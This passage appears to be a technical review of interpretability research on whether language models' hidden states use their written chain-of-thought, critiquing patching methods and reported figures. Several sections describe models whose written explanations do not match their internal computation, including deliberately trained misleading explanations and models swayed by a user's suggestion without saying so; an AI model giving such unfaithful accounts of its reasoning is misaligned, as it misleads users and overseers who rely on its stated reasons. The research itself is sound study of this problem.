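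Studies of how models answer without writing out their steps may not identify the parts of the model that matter when it writes a chain of thought. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for attention heads that contribute when the model has to infer the bridge entity but not when the prompt supplies it. A written chain of thought also supplies the entity, so heads chosen this way might do little once the model has named it.

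### Written steps about fictional creatures

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of written multi-hop traces, using Llama 2 7B. Its problems come from PrOntoQA, a collection of puzzles about invented categories. For example, if tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, is Max bright? The trace starts with the fact that Max is a lempus, copies the rule about lempuses and derives that he is a tumpus. It then copies the rule about tumpuses and derives that he is bright.

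The model can't have memorised anything about tumpuses, so it has to take every fact from the text. Dutta and colleagues divided the trace into ten steps of three kinds: deciding which entity to write about next, copying a fact from the question, and drawing a conclusion such as "Max is a tumpus".

To score the attention heads for drawing conclusions, they replaced the output of every head at the written bridge entity with an average from other problems, then restored one head at a time. They did the same at the entity that follows from it. A head's score is

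(D_all − D_restored) / D_all

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the intact model. A head that undoes all the damage would score 1. In practice, the scores were a poor guide to which heads mattered. Removing a head did more harm the further its score lay from the average in either direction, although a low score should mean that the head contributes little.

The heads selected for drawing conclusions also supported the other kinds of step. With 475 to 663 of its 1,024 heads removed, depending on the step, the model kept 88–100% of its full accuracy. This suggests that the model doesn't have separate mechanisms for deciding, copying and concluding.

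Dutta and colleagues found that the layers' role changes at about layer 16 of 32. In the lower half, attention moves information between related entities, for example from "lempus" to "tumpus". Only non-linear probes could tell related pairs from unrelated ones, and they did so most reliably between layers 10 and 15. The heads that write the next entity into the output all appear from layer 16 onwards.

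These heads get the entity from several places at once. Dutta and colleagues worked backwards from each head to the positions it attended to, and then to the lower heads that had supplied the information there. Some routes led to the trace, some to the question, and some to the solved examples at the start of the prompt, where the same invented names had different roles. The heads used the trace mainly when the model drew a conclusion or was about to draw one. When the model copied a fact, it took the entity from the question.

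Following attention shows where the model gets its information more directly than accuracy could, but it doesn't show what would happen if one source changed. Before "Max is a tumpus", the statement that lempuses are tumpuses appears in both the question and the trace, so a researcher would have to patch the copies separately and together to learn whether one can substitute for the other. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also cites these parallel routes as evidence that a model's internal reasoning is less sequential than its written steps.

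### Tracking a state step by step

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a task with a new intermediate value at every step, similar to tracking five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. The input lists the rearrangements m1 to mn, and the trace gives the overall arrangement after each one, q1 to qn. Each q is one of 60 possible arrangements and follows from the previous q and the next m. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models to write these traces.

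They patched one component at a time with its activation from a prompt that leads to a different next state, and measured the effect as

IE = ½ · [ (P*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P*(q)) / P*(q) ]

Here q is the base run's next state, q′ is the donor's, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the patch. The formula averages the relative rise in the probability of q′ and the relative fall in the probability of q. The result can be very large even if the output doesn't change, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as 99. The formula is better for ranking components than for measuring how often a patch succeeds.

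The largest effects came from the late feed-forward networks at the last written state and the first feed-forward network at the position of the next rearrangement. Individual attention heads had little effect. But when Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the last written state to the next rearrangement, probes could no longer find that rearrangement at the last state. So attention must bring the rearrangement there, probably through several heads at once, which patching single heads would miss.

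They also replaced states in the text of the trace. An error in the last state reduced the accuracy of the next prediction to 0.017, while an error in any earlier state made almost no difference. The model evidently depends on the latest written state, but this accuracy doesn't show that it calculated correctly from the false one. A model that did so would never give the original next state, and a model that guessed among 60 states would give it 1.7% of the time. Counting how often the output followed from the false state would distinguish the two.

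Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on traces that contained such errors, which raised its accuracy after a false last state to 0.896. They propose that the model recovers the true state from the hidden states one position earlier, where it had predicted that state before the false token replaced it. When they blocked attention to that position in the final layer, probe accuracy for the correct next state after the last feed-forward network fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. The same block had little effect on a model trained without errors.

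Text replacement can mislead in this situation. The model trained on errors ignores a false written state, but it still takes the value from a hidden state in the trace. A researcher who changed only the text might wrongly conclude that the model bypasses its trace.

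## Moving trace states into a run that answers directly

A sufficiency test can show what a single trace state does on its own. The researcher patches that state into a run with no trace and checks whether the model then solves a problem it would otherwise get wrong.

Mehrafarin and colleagues ran this test on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. In the donor run, the prompt told the model to reason step by step, and they stored its hidden states at every token of the trace. The base run had the same problem, but the prompt asked for the final number only and forbade steps. At the last position of that prompt, T, they set

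h(T, l) ← h̃(s, l)

for every trace position s and about half of the layers l, with one patch per run. The model then continued freely for up to 400 tokens, and the last number in its output counted as its answer.

| Share of problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with a trace | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch succeeds | 99.5% | 99.7% |

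Mehrafarin and colleagues call the figure in the last row recoverability. It includes most of the problems that the trace got wrong. Llama's traces ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems, and on all but six of these, at least one patch produced the right answer. The researchers conclude that hidden states often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written trace doesn't solve it.

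The base and donor runs use the same question, so they have the same correct answer. If the model answers correctly after the patch, it may have used information in the patched state, or it may have solved the problem itself. When a single value is patched in from a different problem, the counterfactual answer can show that the model used that value.

### One success among thousands of tries

The 99.5% is hard to interpret because a problem needs only one success, and each problem gets a great many tries. Llama's traces on GSM8K average 179 tokens, according to Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers. With 16 layers per token, that makes 179×16 = 2,864 patches per problem. If each patch had the same small chance p of producing the right answer, independently of the others,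 the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)^2864

For p = 0.1% this is about 94%, and for p = 0.2% it is 99.7%.

The patches aren't really independent. Neighbouring tokens and layers often have similar states, and many patches on the same problem will give the same wrong answer. But if each patch had a 2% chance of success, 300 independent tries would produce at least one success on 99.8% of problems.

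The number of tries matters a lot in these results. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs after a patch by their form. In one category, which consists mostly of symbol fragments and repeated tokens, only 3.0% of outputs give the right answer, but at least one does on 29.2% of problems. Outputs that contain little more than a number are right 10.8% of the time, and at least one is right on 92.7% of problems.

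A correct number alone doesn't show that the model calculated it. In one example, James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, and a pack of five costs $3. He needs 20 candles, or four packs, which cost $12. After a patch, the model's whole output was "12". It may have worked out the cost or repeated the older son's age.

Success density, the share of all patches on a problem that give the right answer, is more informative. On the problems where Llama's trace had failed, the density averaged 12.6%, with a median of 8.1%. Problems with a correct trace usually had a higher density. When one problem from each group was paired, the one with the correct trace had the higher density in about 82% of pairs. Correct traces may store more of the solution, but the problems that a model gets right with a trace are also probably easier, so any patch that makes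 the model try again would succeed more often on them.

However, rare chance successes can't explain all the results. In the follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled the patches layer by layer. At layer 29 of Llama alone, with an average of 172 patches per GSM8K problem, at least one patch succeeded on 97% of problems. If each patch had a 0.1% chance of success, that figure would be only about 16%. The patches evidently affect the model in a way that often leads to the right answer, but an arbitrary disturbance at the same position might have the same effect.

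Mehrafarin and colleagues tested this with random vectors on 100 problems. They took about 65,000 patches that had succeeded in Llama and replaced each patched state h with a vector of the same length that pointed in a different direction:

h′ = ‖h‖ · ( α·ĥ + √(1 − α²)·û )

Here ĥ is the direction of the original state, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and α sets how similar the new vector is to the old one.

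| Similarity α | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still succeed | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Most of the successes therefore depend on the direction of the state, but a fifth of them remained when the state was replaced with a completely random vector. That fraction is more than twice Llama's accuracy with the direct prompt, although the test gives more weight to problems on which many patches work, and those are probably the easy ones.

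Mehrafarin and colleagues left out the patches that had failed, because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. That makes sense for measuring how many successes depend on the state's direction, but judging the 99.5% requires counting chance successes. The missing figure is the share of problems on which at least one of 2,864 random vectors would work. It could be high, since 20.7% of 65,000 patches is an average of about 135 successes per problem, though they may be spread very unevenly.

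### Which states work best

If the patches transferred stored results, the best states should be those at the results of calculations, or late in the trace when most of the work is done. The success rates show the opposite:

| Source of the patched state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
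| Numbers that go into calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the trace | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

Numbers outside any calculation are an exception in Llama, at 32.3%. Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute this to such numbers often appearing in the trace's final answer.

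The outputs suggest why verbs and early tokens do so well. These are the figures for Llama:

| Output after the patch | Success rate | Share of outputs, first quarter | Share of outputs, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Equations with little text | 51.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Bare answer | 10.8% | 32.9% | 48.6% |

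The remaining outputs are empty, noisy or contain no final number. Combining these shares with the success rates for each quarter suggests that outputs showing some working account for roughly nine in ten successes when the states come from the first quarter of the trace, and roughly two in three when they come from the last.

After many of the successful patches, the model works the problem out in writing despite the instruction not to show steps. When it does give only an answer, it is right 10.8% of the time, only slightly more often than with the direct prompt and no patch (8.7%). The idea that the patch switches the model into reasoning fits these results at least as well as the idea that it delivers a stored result.

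A switch would also explain how a state from a failed trace can lead to a correct answer. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The trace multiplied 200 by 0.145 instead of 1.45, got 29 pears and gave a total of 229 fruits. When patched with a state from this trace, the model calculated 45% of 200 as 90, found that George has 290 pears, and answered 490. It solved the problem with a different calculation, so the failed trace needn't have contained the correct answer.

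Mehrafarin and colleagues also looked for the combination of relative position and layer that worked on the most problems. When the model had enough room to write, the best combination in the first quarter of the trace recovered 71% or 80% of problems, depending on the output limit. The best combination in any other quarter recovered at most 24%. This test largely avoids the issue of many tries because it uses one patch per problem, although the researchers chose the location by its success on the same problems. The first-quarter result is also close to Llama's 84.6% with an ordinary trace, as one would expect if an early state puts the model back into step-by-step reasoning.

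Some results fit the switch explanation less well. States at numbers led to fewer correct answers than states at words, even when the model wrote out its full reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the state matters, not just the kind of output it triggers, though an output that starts in the middle of a calculation may also be easier to get wrong. When the model gave only an answer, it was right 15.3% of the time after a patch from the last quarter of the trace, compared with 8–9% for the earlier quarters. The trace has often reached its answer by then, so some of these patches probably do copy it.

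### The first word of the answer

A patch can most simply switch a model into reasoning by changing the first word it writes. A model will probably stop after writing "12", but if it starts with "find", it has to finish the sentence.

A patch in the last layer can directly change only the first output token. The model predicts that token from h(T, L), the last-layer state at the end of the prompt, and no later position can attend to that state. The rest of the output is therefore the same as if the researcher had typed the token at the start of the answer and let an unpatched model continue. Since the model always chose its most probable token in the donor run, the typed token is the next token of the trace.

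The success rate in the last layer is therefore the rate at which the model solves a problem when its direct answer begins with one token from the trace. In Qwen, this was 35.3%, compared with 19.8% for the direct prompt alone. No other layer did better, even though patches at lower layers can pass on much more than one token. In Llama, layer 17 of 32 had the highest rate, 32.7%. A patch there can also affect later tokens through attention, but the average over the late layers was almost as high.

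The examples that Mehrafarin and colleagues give for Llama also fit this explanation. They show ten successful patches with states from failed traces. In all five patches at layer 13 or above, the output begins with the token named as the source of the state ("increases", "find", "Rate", "need" and "splitting"). This happened in none of the five patches at layer 11 or below.

The patch with "increases" was at layer 32, the last one. Since a last-layer state determines only the next token, this state must come from the position just before "increases". The labels for verbs, results and so on therefore seem to describe the token the model was about to write, rather than the one it had just processed. If that holds throughout, it explains why patches from verbs succeed, since an answer that starts with a verb tends to turn into a sentence about the problem. Answers that start with a number tend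 to end there, and patches from numeric tokens produced bare answers in 69–81% of cases.

The choice of position adds to the problem. In a trial on 64 problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues found that patches at the end of the prompt reduced the probability of the model's original answer the most, so they used this position throughout. But the model also predicts its first word from this position, and a patch can make the original answer less likely without making the correct one more likely.

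One control would be to take the first token that each patch produces, write it at the start of an unpatched direct answer and let the model continue. If this worked as often as the patch, the patch would have contributed only that token. The control would take little compute, since many of the thousands of patches on a problem must produce the same first token. Neither paper includes it, even in the appendices. The random vectors can't replace it, because a random vector in a late layer will often produce a useless first token, so it should fail more often than a real state under either explanation.

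Patching in states from traces on other problems would be another check. A state from a problem about pears contains nothing about the cost of candles. If it helped with the candle problem about as much as a state from that problem's own trace, the model must have done the computation after the patch.

### Directions built with the correct answers

Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the patches to 25 tasks: GSM8K, StrategyQA (a set of yes/no questions), and 23 difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They labelled each trace state "recovering" if its patch led to the right answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

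For every question, they averaged the recovering states (c⁺) and the failed states (c⁻) from its trace at a late layer, and combined the two averages into a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5·c⁻

They then made the last state of the direct prompt point in this direction without changing its length:

h(T, l) ← ‖h(T, l)‖ · d / ‖d‖

They did this once, before the model wrote anything, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen. The average accuracies over the 25 tasks were:

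| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| With a trace | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average of the failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, each model wrote only 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as in its traces. The directions also led Llama to the right answer on 64% of the questions it had got wrong both with and without a trace.

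These accuracies are less surprising than they look, because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to build the directions. They counted a state as recovering only if the model answered correctly after they patched it in, and they put the direction into the same position as the patch. They therefore averaged states already known to produce the right answer and found that the average usually produces it too.

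Suppose a task has two possible answers, and some trace states make the model say "True" while others make it say "False". The correct answer determines which group counts as recovering, so the direction already contains that answer. On a task that asks whether logical expressions are true, the directions raised Llama's accuracy from 58% to 100% with an average output of three tokens, while an ordinary trace reached 84%. Using the average of the failed states instead lowered accuracy to 7%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so this vector must be pushing the model towards the wrong answer or towards outputs with no answer.

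One could check this by choosing a wrong answer for each question and sorting the states by whether they lead to that answer. If these directions produced the wrong answers just as reliably, the original result would show that a vector can push the model towards any chosen answer, not that the trace contains a hidden solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas don't report such a test, but they acknowledge that the directions depend on the correct answers. They also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and its predictions gave no gain over answering directly.

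The average direction for a task gave no overall gain either, even on the questions used to build it. They conclude that each direction is specific to its question. But the overall average hides large gains on two arithmetic tasks:

| Task | Model | Direct answer | Average direction for the task | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama | 9% | 32% | 85% |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 20% | 44% | 90% |
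| Multistep arithmetic | Llama | 0% | 48% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | Qwen | 2% | 44% | 89% |

The average direction raised accuracy by more than ten points only on these tasks, which are also the ones where written steps help the most. An average over hundreds of problems can't contain each problem's answer, but it can change how the model approaches the problems, for example by making it write out a calculation. On tasks that need no calculation, the same kind of vector often makes the model worse. Llama's accuracy at spotting humorous edits of band and film names fell from 71% to 42%.

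On GSM8K, the questions' own directions gave much higher accuracy than the average, with 86% for Llama, but they had the advantage of the correct answers. Even then, the model usually had to calculate. In one example it wrote "add $21 and $50. $21 + $50 = $71", and its outputs on this task averaged 39 tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas describe the direction as setting the model on the computation that the question needs. When they turned the state fully towards the recovering average at every generated token, accuracy fell to 6%, because the change helps at the start of the answer but interferes afterwards.

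The follow-up also includes a linear probe that predicts from a trace state whether its patch will succeed. Its AUC averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, and probes trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs. Mehrafarin and Konstas checked that the probes weren't simply detecting a state's position in the trace. They didn't check whether the probes were detecting the word the model was about to write, which is usually easy to read in late layers. If the first word decides whether the patch works, a probe could succeed by detecting that word alone.

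### Swapping features instead of whole states

A whole hidden state carries so much information that it is hard to say which part had the effect. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried to narrow this down with sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert a hidden state into a long list of features, most of them zero, and back again. Researchers hope each feature has one recognisable meaning.

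One study used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and word problems from GSM8K. The donor prompt contained three worked solutions before the problem, while the base prompt contained only the problem. At the last prompt token in layer 2, the study replaced the values of K features in the base run with those from the donor run, converted the result back into a hidden state, and measured the change in the correct answer's log probability.

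In the larger model, these swaps usually made the correct answer more probable. In one version, swapping two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, or about a 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, the swaps had mixed effects and often did harm. The 2025 preprint of the paper describes this as a clear scale threshold, while the published version reports only a contrast between the two sizes. The more cautious wording is right, because two models can't show where a threshold lies.

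Despite the title, this experiment is weak evidence about reasoning traces. The model hadn't written anything when the researchers patched it, so its hidden state couldn't contain intermediate results from a trace. The swap could only transfer some effect of seeing worked examples, perhaps just a signal that an answer comes next. A donor prompt with three examples that give answers but no steps would help distinguish that signal from an effect of the worked steps. The size of the effect is also unclear without accuracies, since a 25-fold increase could mean that the probability of the correct answer rose from one in a million to one in 40,000.

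The choice of features raises further doubts. Chen and colleagues ranked the features by how much they differed between the two runs, but randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones. In one comparison, the random features produced a gain of 4.3, while the top-ranked ones produced 1.2. They infer that useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

It could also be a side effect of the method. Chen and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt, so feature 17 in one may not mean the same as feature 17 in the other, and the paper doesn't describe any step that matches them. If the features don't correspond, the swap combines unrelated features, and ranking them by their difference has no clear meaning.

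### Moving the outputs of attention heads

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used real traces but moved only the outputs of individual attention heads. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 simple word problems. In both runs, an example in the prompt taught the model to introduce its result with "The answer is". They took each head's output at every token of the trace and inserted it into the direct run at the position right after this phrase.

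This setup improves on patching the end of the prompt because the patch can't succeed by making the model write out its reasoning. The researchers measured only the model's prediction for the token right after "The answer is", which should be the answer.

They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the prediction differed from the one in the trace run. It is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and about 0.693 when they do not overlap. Inserting the output of any single head had no meaningful effect. They then grouped the trace tokens by part of speech, picked the three best heads for each group and inserted their outputs together. This lowered the average divergence by a little over a third, from 0.3865 to 0.2415.

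Part of that improvement probably comes from the selection, because they chose the heads separately for each problem, using the same measure they report as the result. As a control, they selected heads in a similar way using random activations, which didn't produce a comparable improvement. This control was somewhat too easy to beat, because they tried only one random vector per head, while the real traces supplied activations from many tokens.

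Activations from a trace on a different problem also brought the prediction closer to the trace run, though by less. These activations can't contain the answer to the original problem, so some of the effect must come from something more general than the answer. The measure also tracks agreement with the trace run whether or not that run's answer is right, and the model solved only 21 of the 32 problems with a trace. When an answer is longer than one token, the measure covers only the first.

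Dura and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads by setting their outputs to zero while it wrote its trace. Correct answers fell from 21 to 0. Removing the same number of random heads left 12 correct answers, but removing heads chosen with the random activations left only 4, so much of the damage may come from selecting heads where any interference has a large effect. Some of the failed outputs never reached "The answer is", and others mixed in material from the example in the prompt. Removing the selected heads also reduced correct direct answers from 10 to 4 and correct solutions to bare equations from 11 to 3. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting several functions, including the answer format and the production of numbers, rather than as a circuit for reasoning alone.

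## Measuring how much the answer depends on the trace's hidden states

Testing whether a model needs its trace states requires removing them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues remove the whole trace's states at one layer at a time and convert the resulting fall in the answer's probability into a score.

### The drop and its control

The base run contains a question, a trace and a reference answer y. The donor run has the same question and answer but no trace. For each layer l, the drop is

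Δ_trace(l) = max( 0, log P(y | base run) − log P(y | base run with trace positions patched) )

A drop of 0.6 means that the patch reduced the answer's probability by about 45%, since e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55. If the patch makes the answer more probable, the drop counts as zero.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues compute a second drop, Δ_control(l), in the same way for the control patch at random positions outside the trace, and average it over several draws.

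In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) fine-tuned seven versions of GPT-2 to write a short explanation and then state whether a proof is valid. In two of the seven, patching random tokens shifted the model's verdict more than patching the explanation did, in one case more than twice as much. Without the random-token control, both models would have appeared to rely on their explanations.

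### The mediation index

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues combine the two drops into the CoT Mediation Index (CMI), which ranges from 0 to 1:

CMI(l) = 0, if Δ_trace + Δ_control < 0.0001

CMI(l) = max( 0, Δ_trace − Δ_control ) / max( Δ_trace + Δ_control, 0.001 ), otherwise

The first floor sets the index to zero when both drops are so small that they are probably numerical noise. The second keeps a tiny denominator from inflating the ratio. The "bypass" score is 1 − CMI, so a model with an index of 0 counts as having complete bypass.

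The index is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the effect was:

| Drop from trace patch | Drop from control patch | Index | Fall in the answer's probability after the trace patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 86% |

The patch barely affects the answer in the third row and nearly eliminates the answer in the fourth, yet the index is twice as high in the third row. The floors don't prevent this because they are far too low. The last row counts as complete bypass, although it shows only that the trace patch did no more damage than the control. A researcher who reports the index should also report the two drops.

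### Scores for eleven models

The main results come from 20 StrategyQA questions. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call a layer active if its index, averaged over the 20 questions, is above zero. They also report the average percentage of layers active per question. The last column below gives this as a count out of all question-layer pairs. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Mean index | Layers | Active layers | Combinations above zero |
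|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 32 | 0–31 | 173 of 640 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 32 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 | 81 of 640 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 28 | 0–8, 26, 27 | 46 of 560 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 36 | 2–6, 8–14, 25–29, 33–35 | 37 of 720 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 36 | 0–2 | 14 of 720 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 32 | 29–31 | 17 of 640 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 32 | 29–31 | 17 of 640 |
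| phi-1.5 | 0.0092 | 24 | 21, 22 | 6 of 480 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 40 | 3–5, 38 | 6 of 800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 36 | 33 | 1 of 720 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 36 | none | 0 of 720 |

The index can't be negative, so one question with a positive index is enough to make a layer active. Qwen3-8B's only active layer is active because of a single question. Judging by the layer's mean, the index was close to 1 for that question. In general, the index was zero for most combinations and fairly high for the rest, so the mean largely reflects how often the trace patch did more damage than the control, however small the difference.

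Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models tend to use the trace in narrow bands of layers ("reasoning windows"). That describes phi-2 and DialoGPT-large well. Phi-4-mini-reasoning averages only about four active layers per question, but 20 of its 32 layers are active on at least one question, so the active layers must vary between questions.

The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. The Qwen3-0.6B row is more likely to be wrong, because it lists more layers than the 28 given for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. The paper contrasts Qwen3-0.6B, its example of a model that follows the trace in late layers, with DialoGPT-large, which follows it in early layers. That contrast is unreliable until the Qwen3-0.6B row is checked.

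The paper also compares phi-4 with Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Phi-4 has nearly four times as many parameters but less than a tenth of the mean index. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute this difference in the index to the smaller model's training in reasoning. Another possible explanation is that phi-4 can answer more of these questions without a trace. The comparison would be fairer on questions that neither model can answer without one.

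Phi-mini-MoE-instruct is the only model in the table with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. The researchers suggest that this design spreads the use of the trace over more layers, but a comparison with only one such model can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of the model's other features.

### Misconceptions and word problems

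Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also ran a version of the test on ten questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around common misconceptions. They scored a true and a false answer to each question, and replaced hidden states with noise rather than with states from another run. The index was exactly zero for 17 of the 20 answers, and the highest value was 0.0092.

The prompts for these questions contain no written reasoning, only an invitation to think, so there was no trace to bypass, although the paper interprets this result as near-total bypass and describes the trace as decorative. The highest value was for a false answer, while the true answer to the same question scored 0.0015. This difference is small and comes from one question, so it is far too weak to support the paper's claim of causal evidence of rationalization.

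On 20 GSM8K problems, DialoGPT-large tended to score higher when the problem needed a longer calculation. This fits the idea that a model relies more on its trace when the problem is harder. But DialoGPT-large is an older model trained on online conversations, and it probably can't solve many of these problems.

The patch may instead have interfered with copying the answer from the trace. In the arithmetic examples published with the paper, the researchers wrote the traces themselves, and each trace ends with the answer, which the final answer then repeats. One trace ends "40 * 3 = 120", followed by "Final answer: 120". If overwriting the whole trace makes 120 less probable, the model may have used the 40 to compute the answer or just copied the 120. Leaving the last result out of the trace, or patching only the 40, would help distinguish between these explanations.

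A few published examples are more useful because their traces contain mistakes. In one, the question is (9 + 8) * 2, and the trace gives 9 + 8 as 18, then 18 * 2 as 38. A model is unlikely to get 38 from the question, so a high probability for 38 would have to come from the trace's text.

### When a low score isn't a bypass

As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn, a low index at a late layer may only mean that the information has already left the trace positions.

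Ananthula and Kumarappan give a clear demonstration in a model with only two layers. Each of their synthetic examples contains a short rationale that expresses one of eight values, followed by a claim about that value. They trained one version of the model in the ordinary way and three others with an added objective that rewards the model when a simple classifier can read the correct claim from its hidden states. These three differ in which tokens the classifier reads.

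They then patched all the rationale states in one example with those from an example with a different value. In 64 pairs per version, the model switched to the donor's claim this often:

| Classifier reads | Patch after the first block | Patch after the last block |
|---|---|---|
| No added objective | 31% | 0% |
| The rationale | 89% | 0% |
| The full sequence | 75% | 0% |
| Earlier tokens | 73% | 0% |

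The result is 0% both for models that depend heavily on the rationale and for the one that depends on it least. The update rule predicts this for any last-layer patch at a past position.

Six of the eleven rows in the StrategyQA table list the model's last layer as active. If the researchers patched the output of each layer, following the numbering in the update rule, that layer should always have scored zero. They may instead have patched the input to each layer, which leaves one more attention step after the patch. Otherwise, the patched positions may include the one that predicts the answer, or the code may contain an error.

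Qwen3-4B's index was zero at every layer, including the first, where little or no information can have left the trace positions. So the warning about late layers can't explain its score. Either the model didn't use the trace, or the patch didn't remove the information it was meant to.

There is good reason to suspect the patch. The donor states come from the same token positions as the states they replace. In the paper's prompt templates, the question is followed directly by "Final answer:" and the answer when there is no trace. For the question (23 + 17) * 3, the two runs line up like this, treating each word as one token:

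| Position after the question | Run with a trace | Run without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let's | Final |
| 2 | think | answer: |
| 3 | step | 120 |
| 4 | by | (the run has ended) |
| 5 | step | (the run has ended) |

When a donor state exists, it comes from the answer itself or from the words that introduce it. The patch can therefore insert a state for "120" into the trace, even though the test is whether 120 becomes less probable. If 120 becomes more probable instead, the formula gives a drop of zero.

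The donor run has no states at the remaining positions in the trace. Unless the code fills these positions in some other way, the written calculation stays unchanged, including its final 120. The index would then probably be low even for a model that depends entirely on its trace.

The control has a related weakness. Many positions outside the trace belong to the question, which is the same in both runs. Hidden states don't depend on later tokens, so the donor's states at those positions are identical to the base run's, and patching them changes nothing. A control that patches only those positions can't measure the damage that overwriting does. When the control's drop is zero, the index is 1 for any trace drop of 0.001 or more. This may be why Qwen3-8B scored about 1 in its only non-zero case, although other models' lower scores suggest that some of their controls did have an effect.

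A better donor would be a trace of the same length that doesn't contain the answer, for example one written for another question. The control could then use positions whose states actually differ between the runs. It would also help to express the drop as a share of what the trace contributes in total:

share = Δ_trace / [ log P(y | question and trace) − log P(y | question alone) ]

If the trace raises the answer's log-probability by 2, a drop of 0.6 is 30% of that increase and a drop of 0.06 is 3%, but the index could be 0.5 in both cases. The share is meaningful only if the trace makes the answer clearly more probable, so it is sensible to include only questions that meet this condition.

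Even with these changes, the result would apply only to one kind of patch. A model may compensate for the missing states, and *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports that how faithful a step appears depends on the intervention and the layer. The score can also be low because the model had the answer before the trace, even if it would need the trace on harder questions.

Even when the score is high, the hidden states may hold something different from what the text expresses. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained models to explain short programs and label their properties. A classifier could read the correct labels from the hidden states of the explanation with 98.6% accuracy on average, but the explanations often described other programs. For a program that sorts a list, the model labelled the running time correctly but wrote that the program "Computes the sum of a list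 with a single pass". The researchers had deliberately trained it on mismatched explanations, so the example doesn't show how common this is in ordinary models. But it does show that hidden states can be useful when the text is inaccurate, and patching the whole trace would lead us to attribute their effect to the text.

### Influence carried by whitespace and punctuation

Overwriting the whole trace doesn't show which positions matter. Numbers and names are the obvious candidates, but a model can also store information at other tokens.

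Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* while studying how a user's suggestion affects a model's judgement. They gave Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The suggestion reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. In samples of 500 responses per model, a keyword search and manual check found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that mentioned the suggestion.

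Im and colleagues ran the model on the same response twice, once with the suggestion in the prompt and once without, and compared the next-token probabilities at each token. Since the response text was identical, the suggestion could affect these probabilities only by the direct route or the state route.

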